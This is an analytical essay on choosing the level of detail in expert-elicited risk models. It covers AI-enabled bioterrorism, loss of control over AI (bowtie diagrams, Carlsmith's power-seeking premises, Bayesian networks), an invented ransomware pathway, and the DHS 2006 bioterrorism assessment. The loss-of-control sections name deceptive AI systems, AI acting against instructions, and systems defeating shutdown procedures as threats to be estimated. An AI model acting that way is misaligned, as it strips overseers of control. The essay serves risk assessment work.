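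Google DeepMind's method of adding detail only at the bottlenecks would be hard to apply here. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that no single technical step stops every attempt, and that several imperfect barriers work together.

A finer model would also have to represent the link between ability and willingness. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if science graduates' technical success rises to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if the share who try rises to one in a million instead. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. He suggests joining the two parameters in a submodel, but it would be hard to estimate how much more often people try when they expect to succeed, because virologists don't study motives and terrorism researchers have seen very few cases.

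*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that a panel on biological risk needs experts who can translate test scores into real-world uplift, experts who know biological weapons and can judge whether a scenario is realistic, and people who work in biodefense. Because biological experts lack the incident records that cyber experts have, the paper recommends calibration training and a structured way of drawing out disagreement. It proposes one mixed panel, which suits a model like Righetti's, whose parameters depend on each other, because a virologist and a terrorism researcher can directly discuss the link between ability and willingness.

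### Broad bands for unprecedented events

Modelers of loss of control can't fill a panel with people who have seen comparable cases. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) respond by asking for less precision. Their workbook covers all kinds of AI risk, including loss of control. An assessor works through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and the parts of society it could affect, writing scenarios for each. The assessor then assigns each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, which range from roughly even odds to less than one in a trillion.

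To estimate a likelihood, the assessor divides the scenario into steps. The simplified example is the formula with three factors:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The middle factor needs rewording for loss of control, where the AI system itself acts against people's wishes. Answering the three questions then requires people who forecast AI capabilities, people who test how AI systems behave, and people who know how institutions respond to emergencies.

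Broad bands avoid false precision, but their widths multiply. If each of three factors falls somewhere in a tenfold band, their product can lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. If the true values are independent and spread evenly within the bands on a logarithmic scale, 90 percent of the products fall within a range of about 46-fold. That is much wider than the tenfold band an assessor would choose by judging the whole scenario at once, so dividing the question helps only if the direct answer would often land in the wrong band.

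Wisakanto and colleagues let the user choose how finely to assess a system, according to the time, expertise and data available. One person can fill in the whole workbook, though they strongly recommend a team. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and then use the highest remaining estimate, to avoid understating the risk. Larger teams therefore tend to produce higher figures. If five people's estimates scatter around the truth with a typical error of a factor of three, the highest is typically about three and a half times the true value. With ten people, it is typically more than five times the true value.

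A fine model of an AI system may miss the most important routes to failure. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, and combine their known failure rates. Modern AI systems don't divide into such components, and they may fail in ways that no diagram includes. A list of routes to loss of control therefore needs a large leak term, which is the probability that it happens by a route not on the list, but there are no past cases from which to estimate it.

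### A bowtie with 23 inputs

Some modelers have divided loss of control finely anyway. A bowtie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes and the barriers against them on the left, and its consequences and the barriers that limit them on the right. In a June 2026 bowtie model of loss of human control over advanced AI, the left side has six threats, such as deceptive AI systems and failed shutdown mechanisms, and 17 barriers. The modelers took all the numbers from published estimates and surveys and did not ask anyone questions written for this model.

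For each of six threats, the model multiplies the starting probability by the probability that every barrier fails. It then adds the results. The simulation gives a 12.8 percent chance of losing control by 2070, with a 90 percent range of only 11.3 to 14.4 percent. Published expert estimates span a far wider range.

The range is narrow because the simulation draws each of the 23 inputs independently, so a high draw for one threat is usually offset by a low draw for another. If the literature were too pessimistic about everything, the errors would cancel less. In the modelers' sensitivity test, the result fell to 8.2 percent with all six starting probabilities at their lowest values and rose to 17.9 percent with all six at their highest. That range is three times as wide as the reported one, even though the test left the barriers at their central values.

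Whether barriers fail independently also matters within each threat. Suppose a threat arises with probability 0.2 and faces three barriers that each fail half the time. If they fail independently, the threat gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.025. If a sufficiently capable AI system defeats all three and a weaker one defeats none, the probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, four times as high. The model needs a node for the AI system's capability, as the ransomware chain did.

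### Premises and networks

Other modelers divide the question into the premises of an argument. Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI has six, each conditional on the ones before it. They are roughly that AI systems able to plan and act strategically become feasible, that people have strong incentives to build them, that building ones that don't seek power is much harder than building ones that do, that some cause large-scale harm, that people fail to stop them, and that the result permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

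Other researchers reviewed Carlsmith's argument and gave their own probabilities for its premises. The products of those probabilities varied enormously, with a median of about 9 percent by 2070. A few reviewers left premises blank because they didn't accept his division of the question. A modeler can't treat those blanks as missing data, because they are objections to the model. Someone with a different picture of how AI could go wrong can't express it by assigning probabilities to these premises.

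One way around this is to keep a broad estimate alongside the estimates for each premise. An interactive version of Carlsmith's model lets the user enter probabilities for the premises and a direct estimate from general analogies, such as humanity's dominance over other species, then decide how much weight to give each approach. The weight is one more judgment without data, but it lets the user account for doubt about the list of premises.

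A Bayesian network with 11 propositions goes further by letting one proposition influence several others. Its builder, an expert in modeling inference who says he isn't an expert on AI, supplied the inputs himself, drawing partly on earlier estimates such as Carlsmith's. The resulting risk estimates are 1.7 percent by 2070 and 6.5 percent by 2100.

He argues that leaving a cause out of a model creates a systematic error. In his example, building a general AI system is feasible with probability 0.3, and developers succeed with probability 0.8 if it is, which gives 0.24. He then adds a node for whether developers have an incentive to build it, which they do with probability 0.6. They succeed with probability 0.9 if they have the incentive and 0.05 if they don't. The total becomes 0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.168, and he concludes that the simpler model overestimated. But the new node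 implies that developers succeed with probability 0.56 when building is feasible, while the simpler model assumed 0.8. These are conflicting estimates of the same probability, and the arithmetic can't show which is right. Thinking through the incentive may well improve someone's estimate, but adding the node doesn't improve it by itself.

For roughly the same period, the estimates are about 2 percent from the network, 9 percent from the median reviewer of the premises and 13 percent from the bowtie. Part of the gap arises because the bowtie estimates the probability of a loss of control, while the other two estimate the probability of a permanent catastrophe. The rest comes from different structures and judgments, and no outcomes exist to show which estimate is closest.

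### What splitting achieves without specialists

None of these models, and none of SaferAI's, gave different nodes to different expert panels. For loss of control, the modelers could hardly have done so for every node. Dividing the question still shows where the ignorance lies, as it did for the number of new ransomware gangs:

| Question | Who has seen something comparable |
| --- | --- |
| Do AI systems act against instructions when tests give them the chance? | AI evaluators |
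| Would a company release a system despite warnings? | Regulators and historians of industrial accidents |
| Would operators fail to shut the system down? | Data center engineers, for ordinary failures |
| Would people fail to regain control of a system more capable than they are? | Nobody |

Suppose the first three communities estimate probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The chance of reaching the last question is then 0.1, and the modeler can publish that figure without claiming to know the last answer.

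A company can still use the unfinished model to compare safeguards. If better shutdown procedures cut the third probability from 0.5 to 0.25, the total halves whatever the last probability is, as long as the procedures don't change it. But they might. A system that defeats the better procedures is probably more capable than one that defeats only the old ones, so people would be less likely to regain control of it. If that raised the last probability from 10 to 15 percent, the total would fall by a quarter instead of a half. The engineers who estimate the effect of a new shutdown procedure therefore also need to say what kind of system could still get past it.

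## One attack pathway modelled at three levels of granularity

Each published AI risk model has a single level of granularity, so this section uses an invented attack to show what changes when the same pathway is divided more or less finely. Numbers without a named source are illustrative.

Twenty gangs look for companies with an out-of-date server facing the internet, and each gang attacks 50 such servers a year. If an attack succeeds, the gang takes control of the company's network, copies its data out, locks its files and demands money, and the company loses $200,000. An attempt begins when the gang attacks a server it already knows to be out of date, so getting in is easier than in the earlier ransomware example.

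| Model | Nodes | How the modeler gets the success probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse | 4: gangs, attempts, success, harm | One question |
| Matched | 7: gangs, attempts, harm and four steps | Each step goes to one expert community |
| Fine | 17: gangs, attempts, harm and fourteen steps | One step for each ATT&CK tactic |

The four steps of the matched model are:

| Step | Who answers | Probability, given the steps above |
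| --- | --- | --- |
| The gang breaks into the server | Incident responders | 0.5 |
| It takes control of the machines that matter | Penetration testers | 0.6 |
| It copies the data out before anyone stops it | Network monitoring analysts | 0.5 |
| It locks the files beyond easy recovery | Recovery engineers | 0.4 |

The product is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06. Of 1,000 attempts a year, 60 succeed, and the expected harm is $12 million.

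### Counting the answers

The modeler wants each node at five levels of AI capability, and the experts answer in two rounds, so every node costs each expert ten answers. If one panel of twelve answers everything, the work comes to:

| Model | Answers per expert | Answers from the panel | Full days per expert, at 15 to 20 answers a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse | 40 | 480 | 2 to 3 |
| Matched | 70 | 840 | 4 to 5 |
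| Fine | 170 | 2,040 | 9 to 11 |

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that nobody can fill a model with hundreds of interdependent parameters one expert panel at a time, and tests language models as substitutes for the panels. A modeler can also cut the list. In their model of ransomware against small companies, Murray and colleagues began with the same fourteen tactics and asked their panel about only five of them:

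| Tactics | What the team did |
| --- | --- |
| Keeping access after a restart; evading defenses; stealing passwords | Left them out |
| Researching targets; preparing tools | Set them to 100% |
| Exploring the network (85%); collecting data (90%); controlling the malware remotely (90%); copying data out (85%) | Kept the baseline and asked nothing about AI |
| Getting in (60%); running software (50%); obtaining administrator rights (70%); spreading (65%); locking files (80%) | Asked the panel how AI would change them |

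Each omission had a reason. Gangs now often finish within a day, so they may not need to keep their access, and stealing passwords overlaps with obtaining administrator rights. The baseline probabilities multiply to 6.4 percent. The panel also estimated how AI would change the chance that a victim pays, the number of gangs, the attempts per gang, the ransom and the cost of recovery, for a total of ten factors. The model began with fourteen tactics, but after the omissions its experts were asked about nearly as few attack steps as in the matched model.

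### Twelve experts in separate panels

Separate panels reduce the work for each expert but leave fewer experts estimating each number. If every node had its own panel, twelve experts would allow three per node in the coarse model and fewer than two in the matched model. In the fine model, five of the 17 nodes would have no expert.

A panel can take several nodes if they belong to the same community. Threat intelligence analysts can estimate both the number of gangs and the attempts per gang, and recovery engineers can estimate both the locking of files and the harm. That leaves five panels:

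| Panel | People | Answers each, matched model | Answers each, fine model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat intelligence analysts | 3 | 20 | 40 |
| Incident responders | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Penetration testers | 2 | 10 | 70 |
| Network monitoring analysts | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Recovery engineers | 3 | 20 | 20 |

The matched model needs 180 answers instead of 840. But only two or three people estimate each node, compared with the nine who estimated every factor in SaferAI's ransomware model. If one of the two penetration testers misreads the question or drops out, the estimate for that step depends entirely on the other.

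The fine model has the same five panels and boundaries. The penetration testers do most of the extra work because seven of the fourteen tactics fall within their job. They already know that job as a whole, so dividing it only gives them more chances to be wrong. If every answer in a chain is 5 percent too low, four steps give 81 percent of the true result and fourteen steps give 49 percent.

### When two panels mean different footholds

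The incident responders say that the gang gets in half the time, meaning that it can run commands on the out-of-date server through the server's limited account. The penetration testers take "in" to mean that the gang has an administrator's account on an office computer. Gangs take control 60 percent of the time from that starting point, but only 30 percent of the time from the server's limited account.

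The correct calculation is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.03. The model's estimates of 60 successful attacks a year and $12 million of harm are double the true figures of 30 attacks and $6 million. A reviewer who checked either panel's answer alone would not find the error.

This mistake is easy to make because footholds vary. Murray and colleagues point out that gangs choose software flaws partly for what the flaws let them do next, such as gain administrator rights. In their workshop, the experts' estimates for spreading through the network varied widely, partly because a gang might either exploit another flaw or trick an employee, and AI could help with tricking an employee long before it could help with exploiting a flaw.

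Whether the specialists were still worth using depends on how much they improved on asking all twelve people directly for the success probability. Assume, as in the earlier examples, that one person's direct estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 on the logarithmic scale and that the errors of two people answering the same question have a correlation of 0.3. Assume also that a well-informed specialist's estimate of one step has a standard deviation of 0.4, and that errors are unrelated from step to step.

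| Who estimates the success probability | Mean squared error | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve people, directly | 0.81 | Factor of 2.5 |
| Four specialist panels that agree on the foothold | 0.40 | Factor of 1.9 |
| Four specialist panels that disagree on it by a factor of 2 | 0.88 | Factor of 2.6 |

The four panels' specialist knowledge lowers the mean squared error by 0.41, but the mismatch caused by one misunderstood word raises it by 0.48, the square of ln 2. With these numbers, the specialists do better than the twelve people only if the mismatch is smaller than a factor of about 1.9. If the specialists' errors had a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 0.4, panels of two or three would do slightly worse than the twelve people even with no mismatch.

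The mismatch also makes the model understate the harm that AI adds. Suppose an AI agent raises the chance of taking control from 0.6 to 0.75 for a gang with an administrator's account, and from 0.3 to 0.6 for a gang with the limited one. The model shows harm rising by $3 million, from $12 million to $15 million, while the true rise is $6 million, from $6 million to $12 million. The model therefore overstates the harm without AI by a factor of two and understates the harm AI adds by the same factor.

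A single team can make the same kind of mistake without any panels. In SaferAI's ransomware model, an "affiliate" is a gang of about ten people. To estimate how many attacks a gang attempts, Murray and colleagues collected records of successful ones. The group LockBit, for example, had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims in four years, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. They treated three to four successes a year as a figure for each *person*, assumed that one attempt in ten succeeds, and multiplied by ten people to get 350 attempts per gang per year. If the affiliates in LockBit's records were whole gangs, there is no need to multiply by ten, and the estimate falls to 35.

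Some of their other evidence does concern individuals, including two convicted LockBit members who each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years. They also gave more weight to a separate estimate of 150, based on how many attacks ten people have time for, and settled on 200. Using the second estimate limited the effect of the possible error, but readers can't tell from the 200 that one of its sources may be wrong by a factor of ten.

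### Someone who needs a total

The coarse model suits an insurer setting premiums or a regulator comparing a risk with a limit, because they mostly need the $12 million or $6 million figure. All twelve experts answer every node, giving 40 answers each, and no expert has to start from a foothold that another expert assessed.

The time saved should go to the widest ranges, which probably lie outside the success probability. Murray and colleagues put the number of gangs in their scenario between 1 and 40, with 10 as the most likely value, while their range for spreading through the network runs only from 50 to 80 percent. They reached 10 by starting with about 200 ten-person gangs and multiplying by three shares: 40 percent attack companies of this size, 40 percent both steal and lock data, and 29 percent get in through software flaws. Their sources for the share that both steal and lock data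 ranged from about 30 to 96 percent, partly because the figures measured different things. Using 96 percent would give 22 gangs and more than double the total risk, which modelling the attack steps in more detail would not reveal.

Sometimes the best model for estimating a total has fewer than four nodes. SaferAI's team divided recorded successes by an assumed success rate to get attempts, and the model then multiplies attempts by a success rate to get successes again. Its baseline gives about 13 successful attacks per gang per year (200 × 0.064), whereas the team's reading of the records gives about 35. An insurer who trusts the records could merge attempts and success rate into one node, "successful attacks per gang per year", and ask the experts how AI would change it. The model would then have three nodes, and each expert would give 30 answers.

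A reader of the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* asked whether a detailed model beats simply describing an AI system to experts and asking for the median annual risk. The reader also suggested that attacks might multiply once they become very profitable, and that defenders might spend more once they lose more. Both effects are awkward to put in a chain of steps. Experts can allow for them in one broad answer, but nobody can check afterwards whether they did.

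A total can also be checked against outside estimates. Murray and colleagues scaled up the ransom income of the gangs they modelled to cover all ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. The comparison assumes that every criminal earns roughly the same, but it would have exposed a tenfold error.

### Someone choosing which step to defend

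A company with money for one new defense needs the matched model, because each defense acts on a particular step.

Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, the best step to defend is the one whose probability the same money would cut by the largest proportion, which isn't necessarily the least likely step. Suppose the company can afford one of two measures. Offline backups would cut the chance that the gang locks the files beyond recovery from 0.4 to 0.2. Dividing the network into zones with separate logins would make it harder for the gang to take control. The testers, who assume the gang has an administrator's account, expect the zones to cut the chance of that step from 0.6 to 0.45. With the limited account that gangs really have, the zones would cut it from 0.3 to 0.12.

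| Defense | Success probability, strong foothold assumed | Success probability, true foothold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Offline backups | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Separate zones | 0.045 | 0.012 |

The mismatch makes backups look much better than zones, when zones are slightly better. Getting the boundary between the responders and the testers right therefore matters even more to this user than getting the total right matters to the insurer.

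Backups raise another difficulty because they can affect two steps. SaferAI's team counted a backup server that the gang can't reach as an obstacle to spreading through the network, and noted that it should not be counted again when the gang locks the files. Separate panels would not have that note. If a third of companies keep backups out of reach, and the testers and the recovery engineers both allow for this, the model reduces the success probability by a third twice, and the result is a third too low. The modeler has to assign backups to one step and tell both panels which one.

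If the company is instead choosing between two measures that both act on the testers' step, such as separate zones and a second login code for administrators, the modeler can split only that step. The two testers then answer perhaps 30 questions instead of 10. The fine model would add ten steps that are irrelevant to the choice.

### A team with only two specialists

A small team might have one incident responder and one penetration tester. With the matched model, three panels would be empty. With the fine model, each person would have to give 170 answers, most of them outside their own field.

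The team can first take the number of gangs, the attempts and the harm from published figures, with wide ranges. SaferAI built its ransomware baseline largely this way, from industry surveys, police statements and court cases. The team can then split the remaining factor, the success probability, once, at the point where a gang gains a foothold. The responder estimates how often a gang gets in, and the tester estimates how often a gang that gets in completes the rest of the attack. Each gives ten answers and then reviews the other's answers.

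The two specialists could instead each estimate the whole probability and average their answers. Under the same assumptions as before, the average would typically be wrong by a factor of 3.4. By the break-even formula, splitting once is better if each specialist is usually within a factor of about 2.3 on their own half. The responder probably is, but the tester may not be, because "the rest" includes copying data and defeating backups. If the tester hesitates over those parts, the two should answer the whole question together and use the split only to organize their discussion. Either way, they can agree on what "in" means in a few minutes, whereas twelve people in five panels would need a meeting.

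### The decision rule

The insurer does best with three or four nodes, the company with seven (and perhaps one or two more inside a single step), and the small team with two that it has to estimate itself. The same sequence of choices leads to all three:

1. Write down the decision that the number is for. If it needs only a total, start with gangs, attempts, success and harm, and merge any two nodes whose combined result somebody has already counted.
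2. If the decision is a choice between defenses, split a node only where the defenses act on different parts of it.
3. Name a community that has seen the outcomes of each node. Merge neighboring nodes that belong to the same community, unless the choice between defenses needs them apart.
4. Spread the available experts over the nodes. Merge nodes until each has at least two people, one to answer and one to check.
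5. At each boundary that remains, chosen by the placement rule, describe in one sentence the situation that one group hands to the next, and have both groups agree to it before anyone gives a number.
6. Estimate how far the answers would shift if the groups still misunderstood each other. If that is more than the specialists' knowledge is likely to gain, merge across the boundary and ask one panel the broader question.

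## Signs that a model is too fine or too coarse, and how to repair it

A modeler can follow every step of the decision rule and still choose the wrong level of detail, because some problems appear only when experts start answering questions. The best-documented case is the US Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. Its builders and reviewers argued in public about how finely to divide the problem.

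### A bioterrorism model with 17 stages

The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008) reviews the 2006 assessment that DHS used to rank 28 biological agents by expected deaths. The White House had ordered regular assessments of biological threats to guide spending on defenses. The 2006 assessment used a method adapted from NUREG-1150, the nuclear study, and was an event tree with 17 stages in a fixed order. The early stages cover the kind of group, its target, the agent and the method of release. Later ones cover how the group obtains, produces, stores and transports the agent, and five stages cover chances to stop or detect the attack.

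The tree allows about a billion paths, or more than 35 million for a single agent, and a typical path has a probability of around one in ten billion. Its stages require at most about 153,000 conditional probabilities in total. One production stage accounts for 72,576 of these because it depends on five earlier stages, even though it has only three outcomes.

Intelligence analysts and employees of Battelle, a research contractor, supplied most of the numbers, and the groups settled on each answer by consensus. For the choice of agent, DHS (2008) combined two sets of scores:

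selection probability = (analysts' score)^0.6 × (Battelle's score)^0.4

The analysts scored each agent mainly by how familiar terrorists were with it, and Battelle scored its physical and medical properties. Suppose the analysts score agent A four times as high as agent B, and Battelle scores B four times as high as A. The formula makes A 4^0.2, or about 1.3, times as likely as B, a ratio that neither group gave.

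A separate set of models then estimated the deaths. Only 11 of the 17 stages affected these estimates. How a group obtained the agent, for example, made no difference to the harm. Even so, one agent required nearly 140,000 distributions of harm, each made of 1,000 simulated values.

### The reviewers' objections and the department's reply

In an interim report, the National Research Council called the method adequate but incomplete. In its final report, it advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The reviewers objected to needless complexity, more detail than the available data supported, errors in combining expert answers, and the treatment of terrorists' choices as chance events. In a reply to a draft, DHS (2008) accepted most of the recommendations as workable but disputed the grounds for rejecting the whole assessment.

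One dispute was over whether the experts needed to give a range for every probability. The reviewers showed that the averages alone would produce the same distribution of deaths. If a probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the event happens 20 percent of the time, the same as with a fixed 0.2. DHS replied that without ranges its leaders would have taken the ranking of agents as firm. Both points are correct, since the averages determine the expected result and the ranges show how far the ranking could move. But the averages are enough to calculate the result only if the uncertainties at different steps are unrelated, as the 2006 tree assumed. When one unknown AI capability affects three steps, the averages give the wrong total, 0.05 instead of 0.098 in the earlier ransomware example.

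A more serious fault was in how DHS modeled the choice of agent. Four kinds of group and eight kinds of target make 32 situations, each with 28 possible agents, so the model needed 896 probabilities. Washburn's *Review of BTRA Modeling* (2008), an appendix to the report, describes how DHS avoided asking experts for all of them. Experts gave each agent one score for the "known preferences of terrorists". DHS set the score to zero wherever an agent was unsuitable for the target, then rescaled the remaining scores to add up to 1 in each situation.

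Suppose experts think two agents are equally likely overall, attackers are equally likely to choose either of two targets, and the second agent doesn't work against the first target. After rescaling, the first agent accounts for all attacks on the first target and half of those on the second, or 75 percent overall, although the experts meant 50 percent. Washburn also pointed out that different experts could interpret the question differently, and that an expert who knew about the later formulas might adjust their answer to offset them.

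This node was one of the most influential in the model because three of the 28 agents together had 80 percent of the selection probability. The modelers had used a shortcut to fill it, while the production stages could take more than 100,000 separate probabilities.

The National Research Council also found that DHS had used a wrong formula for repeated attacks. If a group's first attack succeeds, each further attack succeeds with probability p, and the group stops at its first failure, the expected number of successes, counting the first, is 1/(1 − p), or 10 when p is 0.9. DHS's formula gave 1.25, and its attempted correction gave 91. DHS called the first error typographical and replied that it canceled out because the assessment reported each agent's risk as a share of the total. The error cancels exactly only if it scales every agent's risk by the same factor. In the tree, the kind of group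 affected both the chance of repeated attacks and the choice of target, and the target affected the choice of agent, so the cancellation may have been incomplete.

The reviewers' case against the disease model is weaker. They said that the model, which moves people through four groups (susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered), was more detailed than the data on any of the agents. DHS answered that the reviewers had looked at a proposal for the 2008 assessment, and that the 2006 assessment had used such a model for only the six contagious agents. The criticism echoes a letter from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had heard most of one presentation. His main point was that expertise was scarce. He guessed that, for most of the agents, no more than five people in the country knew both the disease and how to model its spread.

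### Faults that a different granularity would not repair

Terrorists choose their targets and change their minds, but in the 2006 model the probability that they would choose an agent stayed the same even if scientists discovered that it was far more dangerous than previously thought.

Suppose attackers choose target A 70 percent of the time, with a harm of 10, and target B 30 percent of the time, with a harm of 8, so the expected harm is 9.4. A new defense then cuts the harm at A to 2. If the probabilities stay fixed, expected harm falls to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8. If every attacker notices and switches to B, it falls only to 8. Dividing the attack into more or fewer steps would not change either figure.

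The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* offers three alternatives: a decision tree in which the attacker picks the most damaging option, an optimization in which the defender invests first and the attacker responds, and a game-theoretic model. Each calculates the attacker's choices, so nobody has to estimate their probabilities.

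DHS objected that its analysts had already considered terrorists' aims, and that an attacker who always finds the worst option would have to predict consequences better than the US government can. If only half the attackers in the example notice the new defense, the expected harm is 5.9. Risk analysts DHS consulted mostly supported event trees, though two wanted other methods alongside them. A DHS attachment suggests reassessing the probabilities after each new defense. That would work, but comparing ten possible defenses would require ten more sets of answers.

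| Fault in the 2006 assessment | Kind of fault | Would merging nodes repair it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five production stages with up to 113,000 probabilities | Too fine | Yes |
| One score per agent stretched over 32 situations | More detail than the experts had answered | Yes, or DHS could ask about the situations separately |
| Attackers keep the same preferences after a new defense | A choice treated as chance | No |
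| Wrong formula for repeated attacks | Arithmetic | Only by removing the stage |
| Results reported as shares of the total | Presentation | No |

Because of the last fault, a defense that cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds would not have changed any published result. DHS replied that its White House readers wanted relative risks and that it could easily remove the scaling.

The US Department of Homeland Security was slow to simplify its risk models. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) still found undue complexity in many of them. The US Government Accountability Office's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that the department's assessments had directly informed 2 of 12 response plans. Complexity may be only one reason for the low number.

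### Signs that a model is too fine

Each of these signs can have another cause, so the modeler should check before merging anything:

| What the modeler sees | What else could cause it | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts give neighboring nodes the same answer | The steps are equally hard | Ask for a case in which one step succeeds and the next fails |
| Experts ask what a condition means, or decline to answer | Poor wording | Reword the question once, and merge if they still can't answer |
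| Recomposed and direct estimates differ widely | People answering directly have overlooked an obstacle | Ask both groups for their reasons |
| The result swings with a node that has no evidence | Nobody knows, at any level of detail | Look for records that cover a broader node |

When each expert gives the same answer for two steps, multiplying the answers makes the panel look more divided than it is. If three experts give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for one step and repeat those numbers for the next, each has probably recorded a single opinion about the attacker twice. The highest and lowest answers for one step differ by a factor of 1.8, but the highest and lowest products (0.81 and 0.25) differ by a factor of 3.2.

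The modelers first asked DHS's experts how likely outcome A was, then how likely B was if A did not happen. DHS reports that the experts found this difficult, so the modelers asked for the shares of all the outcomes together and calculated the conditional probabilities themselves. The difficulty came from the form of the question, and rewording it was enough to fix it.

The new wording let experts give a range for each of four shares, but the shares had to add to 1, so they couldn't all vary freely. Washburn showed that the simulation kept the experts' averages but didn't reproduce all of their ranges, and it never used the range for the last outcome. When a calculation ignores some of the experts' answers, the questions are more detailed than the model needs.

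### Signs that a model is too coarse

| What the modeler sees | What else could cause it | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts split into camps that imagine different mechanisms | They disagree about the same mechanism | Ask each expert to describe the attack they pictured |
| No evidence bears on the node | None bears on its parts either | List the records that exist for each part |
| A decision depends on a part that the model does not show | The options differ only in cost | Calculate the result under each option and see whether it changes |

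Suppose eight experts estimate a step's chance of success at 1, 1, 2, 2, 30, 30, 40 and 40 percent. The median is 16 percent, which none of them believes. If the low group pictures gangs exploiting a second software flaw and the high group pictures them tricking an employee, the modeler can split the node by method and ask how often gangs use each. If a third of gangs trick employees, the combined estimate is about 13 percent. That is close to the median, but it will now rise as it should if AI makes trickery more common.

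The 2006 assessment had 17 stages, too many for its experts, but its main result was still too coarse for some of its users. That result was a ranking of agents, which doesn't show that one defense might work against several of them. Suppose the top agent accounts for 15 percent of the risk and ten low-ranked agents account for 2 percent each. A drug that stopped all ten would remove more risk than a perfect defense against the top agent, but the ranking wouldn't draw attention to it. Washburn made this point about contagious diseases, most of which ranked low individually.

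### Repairs, in the order to try them

The first repair is to merge neighboring nodes that one group answers together, because this gives the experts no extra work. The National Research Council suggested merging five of DHS's production stages, which it considered somewhat artificial, into one, and merging the two stages at which the authorities could intercept an attack. It also recommended dropping the first stage, on how often groups start an attack, and the one on repeated attacks. If the merged production stage had three outcomes that depended on the first four stages, it would need at most about 24,000 probabilities instead of 113,000. Together, the changes would reduce the model from 17 stages to ten and from a billion paths to 1.7 million.

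The reviewers cautioned that the Federal Bureau of Investigation may track plots by the same detailed steps, because evidence such as an equipment purchase points to a particular step. A modeler should ask who else uses a division before removing it.

Next, the modeler finds the few nodes that drive the result and splits only those. In a simple sensitivity analysis, the modeler moves one node at a time from the low end of its range to the high end and records the change in the total. For the invented attack with an expected harm of $12 million, the results might be:

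| Node | Best guess and range | Expected harm, in millions | Share of the uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gangs | 20 (5–80) | $3–48 | 55% |
| Attempts per gang | 50 (25–100) | $6–24 | 14% |
| Harm per success | $200,000 ($100,000–400,000) | $6–24 | 14% |
| Locking the files | 0.4 (0.2–0.6) | $6–18 | 9% |
| Taking control | 0.6 (0.3–0.8) | $6–16 | 7% |
| Breaking in | 0.5 (0.4–0.6) | $9.6–14.4 | 1% |
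| Copying the data | 0.5 (0.4–0.6) | $9.6–14.4 | 1% |

The last column compares the squared widths of the ranges on a logarithmic scale. If splitting the node for the number of gangs narrowed its range to 10–40, total uncertainty would fall by about two-fifths. Knowing exactly how often gangs copy the data would reduce it by about 1 percent. But varying one node at a time misses causes that several nodes share, so the modeler should vary a node for AI capability together with everything that depends on it. DHS planned a similar analysis for 2008 to find which parameters contributed most to the uncertainty in its results.

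If two groups still disagree about what passes between them, the modeler can move the boundary between their parts of the model. In 2006, DHS's experts estimated which target a group would choose, then which agent it would use against that target. For 2008, DHS planned to ask in both orders and combine the answers. Comparing the answers first is worthwhile because both orders must give the same joint probability. Suppose experts say that 60 percent of attacks aim at a certain target and half of those use a certain agent, which makes 30 percent of all attacks. If they also say that 40 percent of all attacks use that agent, then 75 percent of the attacks with it must aim at that target. An answer of 50 percent would show that someone had misunderstood what a probability was conditional on.

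Putting the agent first would also have suited the available experts. The few specialists on each agent could have worked on their own part of the tree, with one boundary between them and the analysts who judge terrorists' preferences.

Then the modeler asks for a direct estimate and explains any unusually large gap between it and the specialists' combined estimate. In the previous section's example, the mean squared error was 0.81 for the direct estimate by twelve people and 0.40 for the estimate by the four specialist panels. If those errors are independent, the squared gap between the two estimates averages 1.21, so a typical gap is a factor of three. A gap larger than a factor of nine (twice as wide on the logarithmic scale) should occur only about one time in twenty. So if the specialists' answers multiply to 6 percent, a direct estimate of 15 percent is within the normal range, but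 one of 60 percent needs an explanation, such as an omitted route.

If nobody can explain a moderate gap, the modeler can average the two estimates on a log scale, with weights that reflect their expected errors. The specialists' 6 percent would get two-thirds of the weight, and the combined estimate would be about 8 percent.

In his letter, which DHS published with its reply, Lipsitch proposed replacing the disease model with direct estimates from a structured discussion of each agent. The participants would be people who knew the disease, the public health response, any animals that spread it, how terrorists might introduce it, and transmission models. He thought a day of such discussion would produce more trustworthy probabilities than the model. Nobody tested this, and the panels would have drawn on the same few people who understood both the diseases and the modeling.

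Finally, the modeler can run a simple model alongside a detailed one, and Lipsitch showed how this can expose an error in the detailed one. For an imaginary disease, a DHS graph showed a total of about 1.4 infections for every initial one. In the simplest model, where each case infects R others on average and R is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − R) times the initial number, so 1.4 implies that R is about 0.29. The modelers insisted that R was above 1, in which case the outbreak should have kept growing until something stopped it. Lipsitch considered their answer implausible.

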